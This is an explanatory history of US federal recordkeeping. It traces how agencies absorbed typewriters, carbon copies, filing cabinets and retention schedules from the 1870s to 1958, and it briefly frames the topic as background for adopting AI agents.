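# How government offices absorbed typewriters, email, spreadsheets and electronic discovery, and what that history says about AI agents

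## Records, records officers, retention schedules and liability

Since the 1870s, government offices have adopted a series of technologies for making, copying, storing and searching documents, starting with typewriters and carbon paper and later including spreadsheets, email and the software lawyers use to search electronic files for evidence. The newest is the AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and taking actions with limited human direction. A chatbot drafts a letter for an official to check and send, whereas an agent may look up the case, write the letter, send it and update the file.

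Agencies had very uneven success with the earlier technologies. In one US Treasury office in the 1890s, the typewriter worked well but changed almost nothing. Clerks in the Office of the Supervising Architect made carbon copies of letters as they typed them, but the office also paid clerks to copy the same letters by hand into books. The archivist Harold Pinkett describes the case in *Investigations of Federal Recordkeeping, 1887-1906*, drawing on the reports of a joint congressional commission that examined the Washington departments between 1893 and 1895.

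Many offices of the time treated the handwritten book as the permanent or official record of what they had sent, so clerks copied letters by hand even when they had a typed duplicate. Ending this double work required no new equipment, only someone with the authority to declare the carbon copy the record. The Secretary of the Treasury did so in December 1897, despite the copyists' opposition. Absorbing a machine means making it part of the agency's ordinary work, records and lines of responsibility, which may happen years after the purchase or not at all.

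### What agencies need documents for

An agency needs documents to do its work, to prove afterwards what it did, to answer courts and the public, and to leave a history. One document can serve all these purposes at different times. During the Civil War the army compiled muster rolls, lists of the soldiers in each unit, for its own administration and without pension claims in mind. By the 1880s War Department clerks were searching more than 400,000 of these rolls to check the service of pension applicants, and had worn many of them to pieces.

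*Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009), in the Code of Federal Regulations, now requires federal agencies to create records that allow officials and their successors to act, let Congress scrutinise the agency, and protect the rights of the government and of the people its actions affect. The requirement includes decisions that officials reach by telephone or in conversation, which would otherwise leave no trace.

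Different people need the same record for different lengths of time. A clerk may have no use for a letter once the case is closed, while a court may want it three years later and a historian after fifty. Keeping everything is impractical because storage costs money and a large, disordered file is hard to search. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), which oversees federal records, takes in only those with lasting evidential or informational value. According to its *Guide to Inventorying, Scheduling, and Disposition of Federal Records* (2025), the vast majority do not qualify.

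### Records, records officers and schedules

Under the U.S. Code's *Definition of records*, which Congress rewrote in 2014, a federal record is recorded information in any format that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and keeps, or should keep, as evidence of its activities or for the information in it. Because the definition includes what an agency should keep, an official cannot take a document outside the law by leaving it out of the files. The definition excludes library and museum holdings and duplicates kept only for convenience. The Archivist of the United States, who heads NARA, decides doubtful cases, and the decision binds every agency.

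Drafts are hard to classify. A rough note that its author never shows to anyone is usually not a record, but a draft is one if it went to colleagues for comment and carries substantive remarks found nowhere else. Marking a document "personal" makes no difference if officials used it for public business. The National Archives' 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* takes the same approach to AI tools, where the status of a chatbot's output depends on what the agency does with it.

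A records officer is responsible for an agency's records programme, which includes drawing up schedules, training staff and checking whether they follow the rules. *Federal Records; General* (2009), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each agency to assign this work to a person and office "with appropriate authority" and to tell the National Archives who the person is. Rank has still been a concern, and a presidential memorandum of 2011 told agencies to name a senior official for records as well. The National Archives' *Federal Records Management* (2017) directs that official to work directly and regularly with the records officer. The regulations also make every employee accountable for keeping accurate and complete records, so in practice the records officer writes the rules and thousands of other people decide whether to apply them to each message.

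A retention schedule is an approved list of how long an agency keeps each kind of record and when it may destroy the records or must send them to the archives. NARA issues General Records Schedules for records common to many agencies. Agencies draft their own schedules for the rest and submit them to NARA for approval. Under law that Congress built up over roughly a century, an agency may not destroy a record unless an approved schedule allows it, and must treat any record not covered by a schedule as permanent.

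NARA advises agencies to use the instruction "destroy when no longer needed" sparingly, because it leaves the decision to individual users. Some then keep records far too long, and others destroy them too early. The instruction is also hard to program into a computer, unlike one tied to a date or the closing of a case.

### One letter, from arrival to the archives

Suppose that in March 2016 a mayor writes to the US Secretary of Homeland Security to object to a department policy, and the Secretary replies in May. The mayor's letter becomes a record when the department receives it in the course of business, and the reply is a record too.

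The next step is capture, when a document enters a system that keeps it as a record, either because a person puts it there or because the system captures it automatically. Staff place the letter, the reply and the background papers in the Secretary's correspondence file. Other copies may remain in several inboxes, but the schedule is chiefly meant to control the copy in the recordkeeping system. If an aide answers from a private account and files nothing, even a good schedule doesn't help, because every later step depends on capture.

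The department's schedule for executive records, set out in the National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority*, makes this correspondence permanent. Staff close the 2016 file at the end of the calendar year, a step called the cutoff. Fifteen years after the cutoff, at the end of 2031, the department transfers the file to the National Archives. Some agencies use intermediate storage before the transfer. For example, a 1997 Education Department schedule in the files of the National Archives sent policy letters signed by the Secretary to a federal records centre one year after cutoff.

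Had the mayor's letter concerned a single programme, such as one investigation, it would have followed that programme's schedule instead. Other letters to the same Secretary have much shorter lives:

| Letter | What the schedule prescribes |
|---|---|
| Substantive correspondence with Congress, other agencies, or state and local governments | Permanent; to the National Archives 15 years after cutoff |
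| Leftover samples of mass write-in campaigns | Destroy 1 year after the last item in the campaign arrives |
| Incoherent or highly insulting mail that needs no answer | Destroy at once, and within 3 months at the latest |

The National Archives' government-wide *General Records Schedule 6.5* (2017) lets an agency destroy a routine question to a customer service centre one year after resolving it. Retention periods like this one are the same for paper and email. They depend on who wrote, to whom and about what, so somebody has to sort the mail, and a sorting mistake can lead the agency to destroy a permanent record.

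The department's acting records officer certified the schedule in April 2013, and the Archivist approved it in July 2014, almost fifteen months later. An agency that adopts a new technology can easily produce new kinds of records in less time.

When an office is sued, lawyers issue a legal hold, an instruction to stop destroying documents that may be needed in litigation. The hold overrides the retention schedule, so even insulting postcards must be kept if they are relevant to the case.

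### Penalties, sanctions and answering for mistakes

Liability, meaning legal or official consequences for a person or an agency, takes three forms in the history of office technology.

**Penalties for destroying records.** The main criminal statute, which the National Archives reprints as *Concealment, Removal, or Mutilation of Records*, applies to anyone who wilfully and unlawfully conceals, removes or destroys a document held in a public office. The maximum penalty is a fine and three years in prison. A person who had custody of the document also forfeits their office and may not hold another federal one. The Justice Department has pointed out that a felony conviction under the ordinary laws on government property requires proof of a $100 loss, which is hard to show for a memo, so prosecutors need a separate statute.

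This law applies only to people who act "wilfully", so it does not cover careless deletion, which is surely the more common problem. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, agencies must still promptly report unauthorised destruction to NARA, including accidental losses.

**Court sanctions for losing evidence.** In September 2000 the Landmark Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for records under the Freedom of Information Act. It then sued and obtained a court order forbidding the agency to destroy relevant material. The order took several days to reach the EPA, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, and in the meantime staff reformatted hard drives and reused the backup tapes that held old email. In *Landmark Legal Foundation v. E.P.A.* (2003), Judge Lamberth held the agency in civil contempt, and it had to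 pay Landmark's legal fees, according to the law firm K&L Gates in *Landmark Legal Found. v. EPA* (2004).

Lamberth penalized the EPA but cleared its former head and two other former senior officials, Route Fifty reported in *Lamberth finds EPA in contempt for e-document purge* (2003). The same group, Landmark Legal Foundation, sought sanctions again in a later case. In 2015 a federal judge found that some of the EPA's searches showed "abject carelessness" but refused punitive sanctions for lack of evidence of bad faith, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on *Landmark Legal Foundation v. EPA*.

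Since December 2015 a similar line has applied to lost electronic evidence in federal civil cases generally. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may impose harsh sanctions only if a party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence (Allman 2020). If the loss was not deliberate but harmed the other side, the judge may order measures in proportion to the harm. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in *Judicature*, recounts that several federal appeals courts had previously accepted that negligence alone could justify an adverse inference, an assumption that the missing evidence would have hurt whoever lost it. The courts are therefore a weaker threat than they were to an agency that loses files through disorganization, unless the loss violates a specific order.

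**Responsibility for a wrong decision.** An agency may keep every document and still pay the wrong contractor or refuse a pension to someone who earned it. Auditors, appeal bodies and superiors then need to know what went wrong and who approved the decision. The arrangements are clearest for public money. Officials who must account for public funds, called accountable officers, keep payment records so that the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor) or an inspector general can examine them. The IRS's published schedule for these records sets the retention period at six years after final payment or cancellation.

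When contractors do an agency's work, they may hold the records that document it. Federal rules therefore require agencies to state in the contract that the government owns the necessary records and that the contractor must deliver them. An agency that leaves out these terms may have to explain a decision without the records behind it.

### Three tests of success

An office can be happy with a new machine and still be worse off in a way that nobody notices for ten years. It helps to ask separately whether the agency reorganised its work, whether records survived and could be found, and whether someone could catch an error and hold a person or office to account for it.

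An agency reorganised its work if it dropped, merged or reordered steps because of the technology. The Supervising Architect's office did not do this, but its records survived rather well because its outgoing letters existed in duplicate.

Clerks made a press copy by pressing damp tissue against a freshly inked letter, and in many departments other clerks then copied the tissue into a book by hand. In 1888 a Senate committee under Francis Cockrell recommended dropping the hand copying, which saved labour. But witnesses had doubted that the tissues would last, and Pinkett faults the committee for setting no specific safeguards on ink and paper. Some offices came to rely on press copies alone, and after a few years these became too faded to read.

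Besides surviving, a record has to be findable by the people who need it. In the same period the Treasury's Second Auditor, who settled soldiers' pay claims, had the army's payment vouchers filed by paymaster. Claims came from soldiers, so the auditor's staff could not easily look up the vouchers for a claim, and they kept asking the War Department for information already in their own files.

Catching errors also requires a way to trace a result back to its source. In 1887 Captain Fred Ainsworth of the War Department began putting soldiers' medical histories on index cards, one for each hospital register entry, arranged by regiment and name. This changed the work completely and let clerks find a man's history quickly. Ainsworth also had the file number and page of the original register written on every card, so anyone could check the card against it. That meets half of the third test. Pinkett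 does not mention any record of which clerk had copied the entry, so a checker could correct a mistake without necessarily learning who had made it. Without the page references, the cards would have been just as quick to search, but a copying error could have cost a veteran his pension because nothing on the card would have led anyone back to the register.

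## Typewriters, carbon copies and filing cabinets, 1878 to the 1930s

Ainsworth's cards were unusual for 1887. Most Washington departments still handled their correspondence with bound books and folded papers, a routine that had developed around handwriting and was already established when the typewriter arrived.

### A letter in the age of the pen

Much of the old routine for handling letters survived until 1906 at the General Land Office, the Interior Department bureau in charge of public land. Pinkett describes it from the reports of officials who inspected the office that year. When a settler wrote to the office, a clerk in the registry room entered the letter in a bound register under the sender's name, with the date, a file number, a summary of the contents and the division that would deal with it. When the letter reached the division, another clerk usually entered it again in the division's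 own register, adding only the initials of the clerk who had to act on it.

In most of the older departments, clerks also folded each letter into a narrow packet about eight inches long to fit a pigeonhole or document box. This hid the text, so someone wrote a short summary on the back, a practice offices called briefing.

The office sent its reply in longhand and needed a copy. The Early Office Museum's *Antique Copying Machines* describes how one was made, following a reviewer of the equipment at London's 1851 exhibition. The writer used special copying ink and did not blot it. A copying clerk dampened a tissue page in a bound book, laid the letter face up behind it, and put oiled paper on either side to keep the moisture from spreading. The clerk then closed the book and screwed it down in an iron press for a minute or two. Some of the ink soaked through the tissue, so the copy was legible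 from the front.

This gave the office a book of outgoing letters in date order, and finding one required an index. Many offices did not trust the tissue to last, so a copyist also wrote each letter out by hand in a "permanent" record book with its own index. One letter and its reply could therefore produce two register entries, a brief, a press copy, a handwritten copy and several index entries, with the settler's letter in a pigeonhole and the reply in a volume elsewhere.

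### What the new equipment made unnecessary

A trained typist worked about three times as fast as a clerk with a pen, according to Yates's *Evolving Information Use in Firms, 1850-1920* (1992). Easier copying was a larger gain. Ralph Wedgwood had patented a crude carbon paper in 1806, but offices made little use of it because a steel or gold pen could not press hard enough without tearing the paper or ruining the nib. Typewriter keys could press hard enough, so a typist could make the file copy while typing the letter. A strong typist using thin paper could make up to ten copies at once.

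A carbon copy was also a loose sheet, so an office could put it in the same folder as the letter it answered. The vertical filing cabinet held these folders upright. Places Journal's *The Filing Cabinet* traces the cabinet to Nathaniel Rosenau, the secretary of a charity in Buffalo. In 1892 he asked the Library Bureau, a library supply company founded by Melvil Dewey, to build a larger version of index card drawers. The company showed vertical files at the Chicago World's Fair the next year.

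| Old step | Why offices did it | What made it unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Folding and briefing | Letters had to fit pigeonholes, and a folded letter is unreadable | Flat papers standing in a drawer |
| Press copying | To keep a copy of what went out | Carbon copies |
| Copying by hand into record books | Press copies might fade | Durable carbon copies |
| Registers and most indexes | Clerks stored papers by number or date | Filing by subject or correspondent |

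Typewriters, carbon copies and filing cabinets worked best together. An office that typed its letters but still copied them by pressing them into a bound book wrote faster but kept the old records system. An office that made carbon copies but bound them into volumes still had to look in one place for the letters it received and another for its replies.

### Buying the machines

The Agriculture Department ordered its first typewriter in 1878, and by 1900 the federal government was ordering about 10,000 a year, according to American Diplomacy's *Technology and Foreign Affairs*. The State Department was much slower to adopt them. Secretary of State James Blaine introduced typewriters there during his second term, from 1889 to 1892, but clerks seldom used them for much of that decade.

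The surviving files show that the switch to typing was piecemeal. Clerks wrote the file copies of instructions to the London embassy by hand until August 1898, when they switched to typing in the middle of a message. They kept copying notes to the Spanish embassy by hand until June 1901, and instructions to Lima until about June 1903. Yet the legation in Lima had been sending typed reports to Washington since late 1897. Staff in Havana typed some enclosures as early as 1888, and in 1898 the new consul at Puerto Cabello in Venezuela apparently brought a typewriter from home.

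People objected to typing on three grounds. One was legal. Custom and some laws expected documents to be handwritten or printed, and typed ones were neither, so legislators had to confirm that they were valid. Congress took a similar step for land titles in March 1895, when it authorised the General Land Office to use typewriters for the patents that transferred public land to private owners. The objection was serious because a family could lose its farm over a doubtful title.

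Others argued that blurred type harmed the eyes, and cited as proof that more people than ever wore glasses. Diplomats objected mainly that typed letters were discourteous. A typed letter suggested that a clerk had seen it, and some recipients thought it implied that they could not read handwriting. Julian Pauncefote, the British ambassador in Washington, was still sending handwritten notes at the turn of the century, though the embassy sometimes typed the long enclosures.

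The State Department's mail was growing too fast for its old methods to last, from 37,000 messages in 1897 to 94,000 in 1907. Elihu Root, a corporate lawyer who became Secretary of State in 1905, complained of having to work in "the office of a village squire". According to Places Journal, he once asked for a handful of letters, received several heavy bound volumes and promptly demanded vertical files. The department began filing its papers by numbered subject in 1906, some fifteen years after it got its first typewriter.

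### The Senate counts the copyists

The Cockrell committee of 1887 to 1889 was the first to measure the cost of the old routine across the departments. It asked each department to trace a typical piece of business and name the employees who handled it at each stage. Committee members reportedly sat beside clerks to watch them work. The committee found 192 people whose job was to copy press copies into record books by hand, including 94 at the Treasury, 39 at Interior and 32 at the War Department.

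Some offices took the committee's advice to stop this copying before they had a better kind of copy, and were left with press copies that faded. The copyists' work was slow and mostly wasted, but it protected against a real defect in the tissue. The 1889 law on destroying useless papers, which also came out of this inquiry, had flaws too.

In January 1889 the Secretary of the Treasury wrote to Cockrell that the department was giving up hand copying in favour of press or carbon copies. But Treasury clerks, including those in the Supervising Architect's office, were still copying by hand during the next inquiry, between 1893 and 1895.

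This second inquiry was the joint congressional commission chaired by Alexander Dockery of Missouri, which hired three outside business experts. Its evidence included an 1895 report from the head of the General Land Office that every division was seven years behind in transcribing its press copies. The backlog came to about 1,700 volumes of 500 pages, or 850,000 pages, and would take eighty copyists two and a half years to clear. By its own standard, the office had no permanent record of its letters from those seven years, only the tissue copies, which were ageing.

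The same office employed 36 clerks to write out land patents and lists by hand. The commission calculated that typewriters and carbon paper would save the time of at least 20 of them and greatly reduce copying mistakes. It suggested typing three copies of each patent at once, for the applicant, the permanent record and the working file.

The commission proposed a compromise for ordinary letters. Offices would type each letter with a carbon copy and also make a press copy. They would use the press book for daily reference, discard it when it wore out, and keep the bound carbons as the permanent record. Chemical tests had shown that some carbon copies would outlast some handwriting, which answered the doubts about durability better than Cockrell's committee had.

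The Treasury's order of December 1897, which its copyists had opposed, put this into effect. The department had to repeat the substance of the order in July 1902. It kept binding its carbons into volumes until December 1905, when another order required clerks to file each carbon with the papers it belonged to. Typewriters and carbon paper did not change how the Treasury kept its files until seventeen years after it first reported that it was ending hand copying.

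### Ainsworth's cards and the muster rolls

The War Department's card system reorganised the work much faster, without any new machine. After Ainsworth dealt with the hospital registers, the Cockrell committee had to decide what to do about the Adjutant General's worn-out Civil War muster rolls.

The committee considered binding the rolls flat or printing them, which would have protected the paper but left each soldier's history scattered across many rolls. Clerks had also been compiling registers regiment by regiment for several years, but by the end of 1887 they had finished only the six New England states. The committee chose cards because they could bring together everything about one man and protect the worn originals. It told the department to drop the registers, and the card system spread quickly through the War Department in the 1890s.

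Two decades later, the habit of copying records onto cards had become a burden. In 1911 the Taft Commission, the last of the period's four inquiries, cited the Adjutant General's Office as an example of outdated practice. Its clerks folded and briefed incoming letters, wrote abstracts of them on cards, and copied outgoing letters in full onto more cards, usually by hand. Cards had been an excellent way to gather one soldier's history from thousands of rolls, but for letters, a carbon copy in a folder would have required far less writing.

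### The Keep Committee and the Interior Department

In 1905 President Theodore Roosevelt appointed five officials under Charles Keep, an assistant secretary of the Treasury, to bring business methods into the departments. In a case from that year that became famous, an Indian agency asked for a $6.75 stove for its infirmary on 10 February and received it on 1 May. The purchase produced 17 letters, two of them signed by the Secretary of the Interior, and ten other papers. When Roosevelt retold the story, he moved the request back to the autumn.

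The committee found that most departments still folded and briefed their letters and that the press copy remained the main record of outgoing mail. The main adjudicating divisions of the Bureau of Pensions, however, kept no copies of their letters. The writer noted a short summary on the jacket of the case instead. This was economical, but if a pensioner later disputed what the bureau had promised, the bureau had only its employee's paraphrase to go by.

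The Secretary of the Interior's office was still copying press copies into bound volumes with pen and ink, and was three months to three years behind. Its division chiefs defended the volumes as the better permanent record, but admitted that hardly anyone consulted the books when a good press copy was available, and that durable carbons would serve just as well.

From 1907 the Interior Department dropped handwritten letter books, folding and briefing, and by 1911 most of its bureaus had flat or vertical files with carbon copies. Pinkett traces much of this directly to the committee's recommendations, though the committee never published its report on correspondence and Congress cut off its work in 1909. It probably helped that James Garfield, one of the committee's five members, became Secretary of the Interior in March 1907 and could order the changes.

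### The Taft Commission's half-million dollars

President Taft's inquiry began in 1910 with money from Congress and became the Commission on Economy and Efficiency in 1911. It was by far the most thorough of the four. Every office that handled correspondence had to report who did each step, how much of their time it took and what that time cost. *The Taft Commission and the Government's Record Practices*, by the archivist Glenn, reports that the executive departments used more than 250 filing systems, only a few of which the commission regarded as logical. Most simply numbered papers as they came in, so clerks could find nothing without registers and indexes. Each year the clerks filled 800,000 register pages and 8,000,000 cards, at a cost of $502,662.90 in salaries.

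The commission put the cost of briefing at $88,524.12 a year and expected to save a little over $31,000 by replacing press copies with carbons. It also calculated what each department spent per thousand letters received, excluding filing. Agriculture spent $5.84 and the War Department $81.40. Glenn warns that the departments may have counted different things, and a fourteenfold gap looks too wide to be explained by inefficiency alone.

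Some offices began fixing their faults as soon as they had to describe them on the form. The president's secretary, Charles Norton, heard of this and wrote to the departments in February 1911, asking them to hold off on changes until the commission had reported. The report came about a year later and recommended using flat vertical files, ending briefing and press copying, keeping as few registers as possible, and filing by subject, preferably with decimal numbers like those in libraries.

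The decimal numbers were the commission's most influential proposal, but Glenn doubts that they did much good. A decimal scheme allows only ten main headings, so the subjects an agency mainly dealt with ended up under codes too long to remember. New topics often had no logical place, so clerks tended to file them under "000 General".

### Were private firms really ahead?

The commission measured government offices against businesses. It wrote to fifteen companies, including Western Union and Carnegie Steel, and all of them had replaced press copies with carbon copies. But these were very large firms, and the Early Office Museum, drawing on Yates, notes that many smaller ones kept their press books for years afterwards.

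Yates follows one manufacturer closely, the Scovill brass company in Connecticut. Scovill's outgoing mail had roughly doubled in a few years when it adopted the typewriter in 1888, a decade after the Agriculture Department did. It gave up press copying only in 1911, fourteen years after the Treasury's order, and at first it bound the loose carbons into volumes separate from the incoming letters, as the Treasury had done. It moved to vertical files at the end of 1913, after studying the system at another brass company.

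Some firms handled the new equipment worse than government offices did. At Du Pont, the explosives maker, the head of the company insisted on a quill pen, and in the 1880s the clerks had to plot to get a typewriter into the office. A younger du Pont bought all the new equipment to look modern, then did the typing himself and managed as erratically as before. In some places the government was ahead of business. Captain Henry Metcalfe was using cards to track time and materials at an army arsenal around 1880, and he published the method for manufacturers to copy.

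In Yates's account, the more advanced firms shared a belief in "system", spread by magazines, consultants and engineers, and had managers who could impose it. John Goss, the son of Scovill's president, began issuing written orders in one small department despite passive resistance from all sides. Within a few years he was general manager and issued them to the whole company. No government reformer of the period had comparable power over every department.

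The evidence on Britain is thinner. *American Diplomacy* recounts that the *New York Times* teased the British in 1897 for having comparatively few typewriters, but a teasing remark in an American newspaper is weak evidence. British offices were not hostile to machines as such. In 1855 a London stationer advertised small lithographic presses for making copies and claimed that all the government offices had them, although American offices seem hardly to have used them. Press books lasted a long time in Britain too, and one London organisation still had them in the late 1950s.

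### Why departments kept the press copy

By 1911 most agencies were already making both carbon and press copies of their outgoing letters. They filed the carbon with the letter it answered and kept the press copies in order of date. The Taft Commission advised them to stop making press copies, but most departments refused, mainly because they thought a press copy would stand up better in court than a carbon.

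The Bureau of Corporations gives the objection its strongest support, because its office practices were otherwise modern. Congress created it in 1903 to investigate big business, and lawyers ran it. Fishbein's *Records Management in the Bureau of Corporations* rates its records programme among the best in the government. The Bureau typed nearly everything from the start, filed its papers flat and had an electric press copier. Yet it used no carbon paper until 1911, and then only because the commission insisted.

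Its staff preferred press copies to carbons for two reasons. A carbon did not carry the signature, because the official signed only the top sheet. If someone corrected the top sheet after taking it out of the machine, the carbon might still show the old wording. A press copy was made from the finished letter, so it showed both the signature and any corrections. Other offices added that press copies were easier to bind and the paper was cheaper.

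The argument is good but limited, as the Keep Committee's specialists had already shown in 1906. They reported that a court would accept a copy only when nobody could produce the original, and would then want to know whether the copy was accurate and whether the office had really sent the letter. Both answers depended on the office's routine for checking and initialling letters, whatever method it used to copy them. A press copy proves the wording of a signed letter on the day someone pressed it, but not that anyone posted it.

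The Taft Commission had an even more direct answer in a nine-page memorandum that Wilson Wilmot, a member of its staff, wrote in September 1911. Citing court cases, Wilmot concluded that judges gave carbon copies more weight than press copies. The recommendations that the commission sent to every department in February 1912 compared the two kinds of copy on permanence, economy and adaptability, but did not mention evidence. The commission printed Wilmot's memorandum as an appendix to a report on the Adjutant General's Office, where an Interior Department lawyer had no reason to look. Fishbein suspects that leaving evidence out of the recommendations may have been what held the Bureau of Corporations back.

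The potential savings gave nobody much reason to push for ending press copies. Dropping them would have saved $31,000 a year across the whole government, about a sixteenth of what the departments were spending on registers and cards, and a cautious chief clerk could reasonably think that a fair price for insurance.

### Nobody checked

In his April 1912 *Message to the Congress on Economy and Efficiency in the Government Service*, Taft reported radical changes in the departments, including the replacement of press copies with carbon copies. The War and Navy Departments stopped press copying in 1912 and the Justice Department's central files followed in 1913, but Glenn found that most agencies continued, many into the 1930s. Outside the War Department, most offices that kept registers of their correspondence also continued to do so.

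Taft had asked department heads to adopt the recommendations "so far as may be practicable" and to report any offices where they would not work. Most heads sent in their reports, but nobody in the administration reviewed them or challenged the exceptions, so each department decided for itself.

In January 1912 President Taft told Congress that special inquiries at irregular intervals could bring only temporary benefits, because good administration is a continuous problem. In April he asked for $200,000 to continue the commission's work for another year. Congress, which was already at odds with him over how to prepare the budget, gave the commission $75,000 and limited the number of well-paid staff it could employ. The commission closed at the end of June 1913.

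Krauskopf observes in *The Hoover Commissions and Federal Recordkeeping* that for more than twenty years after 1912 no one examined recordkeeping across the whole government. When the new National Archives surveyed the departments between 1935 and 1937, its staff found chaotic methods in many agencies, with duplicate files and no consistent filing patterns. By then typewriters were everywhere, and they had made it very easy to produce an extra copy.

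## How agencies gained the power to destroy records, 1853 to 1958

In 1853, after frauds came to light in California land claims, Congress made it a crime to wilfully destroy public records. Until the 1880s, no general law allowed officials to discard even worthless papers, so agencies kept everything, according to Beers's *Historical Development of the Records Disposal Policy of the Federal Government* (1944).

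The offence was worded very broadly. In *United States v. De Groat* (1887), a federal judge in Michigan read the jury the version then in force, which applied to papers in any public office "without reference to the value". The defendants had taken internal revenue papers from a barn where the government was storing them. The judge told the jury not to convict, because the offence required an intent to destroy a public record as such, and the men may have thought they were taking old paper. An official clearing out an attic could not use that defence, since he knew the papers were records. Today's version, in the U.S. Code's *Records and Reports* (2012), adds that the destruction must be unlawful, so an official who follows an approved schedule does not commit the offence.

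Offices were filling up with paper before the typewriter arrived. In 1870 a War Department board reported that most of the department's yearly intake of paper lost all value sooner or later, including failed job applications and letters that accompanied other documents. By 1872 the Treasury was adding 7,688 cubic feet of records a year, roughly a cube twenty feet on each side. The files occupied clerks' rooms and parts of the public halls.

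In September 1877 a fire destroyed part of the Interior Department's building, and President Hayes appointed an army engineer and two architects to inspect the others. They found that old files would make a fire in most of the buildings hard to control. They considered recommending that departments destroy some of the files, but decided against it because seemingly trivial papers had helped to expose false claims against the government, and they thought it hardly possible to tell which papers were useless. They asked for a fireproof building instead, but Congress never paid for one.

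The Postmaster General then asked for authority to destroy old files. Congress granted it in 1881 for papers that his department did not need for current business and that had no "permanent value or historical interest". More than sixty years later, Beers complained that this phrase had plagued disposal work ever since.

### Lists for Congress

The Cockrell committee's act of February 1889 extended the power to every executive department. A department head sent Congress a list of useless papers with a short statement of their condition and character. Two senators and two representatives examined the list, and if they agreed, the department sold the papers as waste and paid the proceeds into the Treasury. The Treasury's first list, in January 1890, ran to 118 printed pages and covered about 400 tons of paper, which sold for a little over $8,000.

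Nobody involved in this process was required to know anything about records. Most lists gave brief titles without dates or quantities, so the four members of Congress could hardly tell what they were approving. Pinkett thinks departments probably destroyed many records of research value under the act. In March 1912 President Taft ordered departments to show their lists to the Librarian of Congress first. The library's manuscripts staff could then ask for samples, but they still had to work from the same brief titles.

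The Library of Congress and the navy's own archives office both reviewed the navy's lists of papers to destroy, but Beers found that they missed some valuable papers. A list printed in January 1921 included correspondence of the navy's Engineer Corps from the 1840s and similar records on the construction of new warships in the 1880s. Beers judged these no less valuable than related papers that survived.

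The Agriculture Department had more freedom to destroy records and did worse at preserving them. A special act of 1907 let its secretary approve destruction without asking Congress. By one estimate, the department destroyed over half of its records from 1862 to 1889. Beers suspects that the custodians destroyed them to be rid of the historians who kept asking to see them.

Some officials were unwilling to destroy any records. In 1887 the Quartermaster General of the Army shipped 575 boxes of old records from Washington to an arsenal in Philadelphia, where a federal survey found them fifty years later.

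### Rules that covered future papers

The 1889 procedure worked better for a single large clear-out than for an office that received the same kind of paper every day. The Treasury auditor who handled the Post Office's accounts had tons of old money orders in a Washington basement. Clerks needed one only if somebody applied for payment of an outstanding order, and they could not find it without sorting the whole pile.

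According to Pinkett, the 1889 act did not allow the auditor to destroy these papers, so the Dockery Commission drafted a separate bill. The resulting law of July 1894 allowed the destruction of money orders and related papers more than ten years old, but people holding unpaid orders could still redeem them. By the end of the year the auditor had sold about 3,000 full mail sacks, weighing 224 tons, for $1,650.

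The law specified a kind of paper and an age, so the auditor did not need to send Congress a new list every year. Congress lowered that age to seven years in 1897 and, for most of the papers, to three in 1908. Pinkett sees special laws like this one as an early form of the modern retention schedule.

An 1898 law on mail routes already contains every part of a schedule entry:

| Part of the entry | What the 1898 law provided |
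|---|---|
| Record series (the kind of record) | Reports of the arrival and departure of the mails, and certificates of the carriers' oaths |
| Trigger (what starts the clock) | The end of the contract term the papers relate to |
| Retention period | One year |
| Final action | The department may destroy them |

Suppose a carrier's contract ran from July 1898 to the end of June 1902. From the end of June 1903, the Post Office could destroy all the contract's reports, the oldest of which was by then nearly five years old and the newest just over one. If the waiting period had started on the date of each report, clerks could have destroyed the earliest ones in 1899, when the contract had three years left and a dispute over late deliveries was still possible.

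In 1917 the Coast Guard produced the earliest full schedule that Beers could find. It listed which records to keep permanently and which to destroy at once or after a stated time. By 1930 the Forest Service had a schedule for all its records.

Most other agencies still left the decision to individual offices. In 1925 a Budget Bureau committee on office procedure found that only 17 of one department's 46 field offices had reported any papers for its latest disposal list. One office wanted to keep a class of papers for 25 years that another considered useless after three. The committee proposed that every bureau examine a sample of each kind of paper it held and decide in advance how long to keep it. Most departments replied politely, and several said they were already doing this, but the committee did not follow up. Beers doubts that any agency carried out the full survey.

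### The Archivist's review, 1934 to 1945

The National Archives Act of 1934 created an Archivist of the United States with power to inspect any agency's records. According to the Act's text in the CIA's *Laws and Regulations Relating to Disposition of Federal Records* (1971), the Archivist also sent Congress the lists of papers to destroy, with the agreement of the agency concerned. For the first time, an office whose main business was records reviewed the lists.

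An act of the U.S. Congress in August 1939 required agencies to send the Archivist samples of each kind of record they wanted to destroy, because titles alone were uninformative. The act also prohibited destroying federal records under any other procedure, which ended private arrangements like the Agriculture Department's.

The improved review still covered papers that had already piled up, and agencies kept submitting lists of the same kinds of record. The Justice Department sent Congress five lists in 1939, sixteen in 1940 and thirty-two in 1941. The Records Disposal Act of July 1943 therefore let agencies submit schedules that also applied to future records. The National Archives (1944) welcomed this as the first continuing authority for regular disposal, although the 1894 money-order law had given the same authority for a single kind of paper.

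The 1943 act dropped the old phrase about permanent value or historical interest. Reviewers now asked whether a record had enough "administrative, legal, research, or other value" to justify keeping it. The act also defined records "regardless of physical form or characteristics", which mattered a great deal once agencies had computers.

The archivists expected agencies to send a great many schedules. Perlman, in *General Schedules and Federal Records* (1952), recalled that by October 1944 only 26 agencies had sent any, and only six had scheduled a substantial part of their records. Writing a schedule takes skilled staff, and both the agencies and the National Archives were short of people during the war.

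Congress amended the act in July 1945 so that the Archivist could write the first General Records Schedules, which covered personnel and accounting files among others. A later schedule, GRS 20 on electronic records, led to a lawsuit over email. By the early 1950s the general schedules covered almost 4 million of the government's more than 23 million cubic feet of records.

### The records officer and the chain of approval

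A general schedule was of little use to a filing clerk until the agency's records officer had adapted it. One early item set a retention period of three years for a personnel office's routine correspondence, and another set two years for reports to the Civil Service Commission. Some offices filed the two together. The archivists could not word the schedule to fit every office, so they let each records officer decide which period applied to the mixed file.

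The archivists' 1946 schedule for accounting records listed them by form number, which worked badly. When the archivists revised it, they grouped the records by type of transaction, so that one entry could cover nearly all the government's contract and procurement files.

At first, agencies could also ignore the general schedules. The Budget Bureau thought it illogical to issue standards and then make them optional, but the archivists argued successfully that agencies had to take their own circumstances into account. Congress has since made the general schedules mandatory under the U.S. Code. Where an agency's own schedule gives a different retention period, the agency must normally apply the shorter one.

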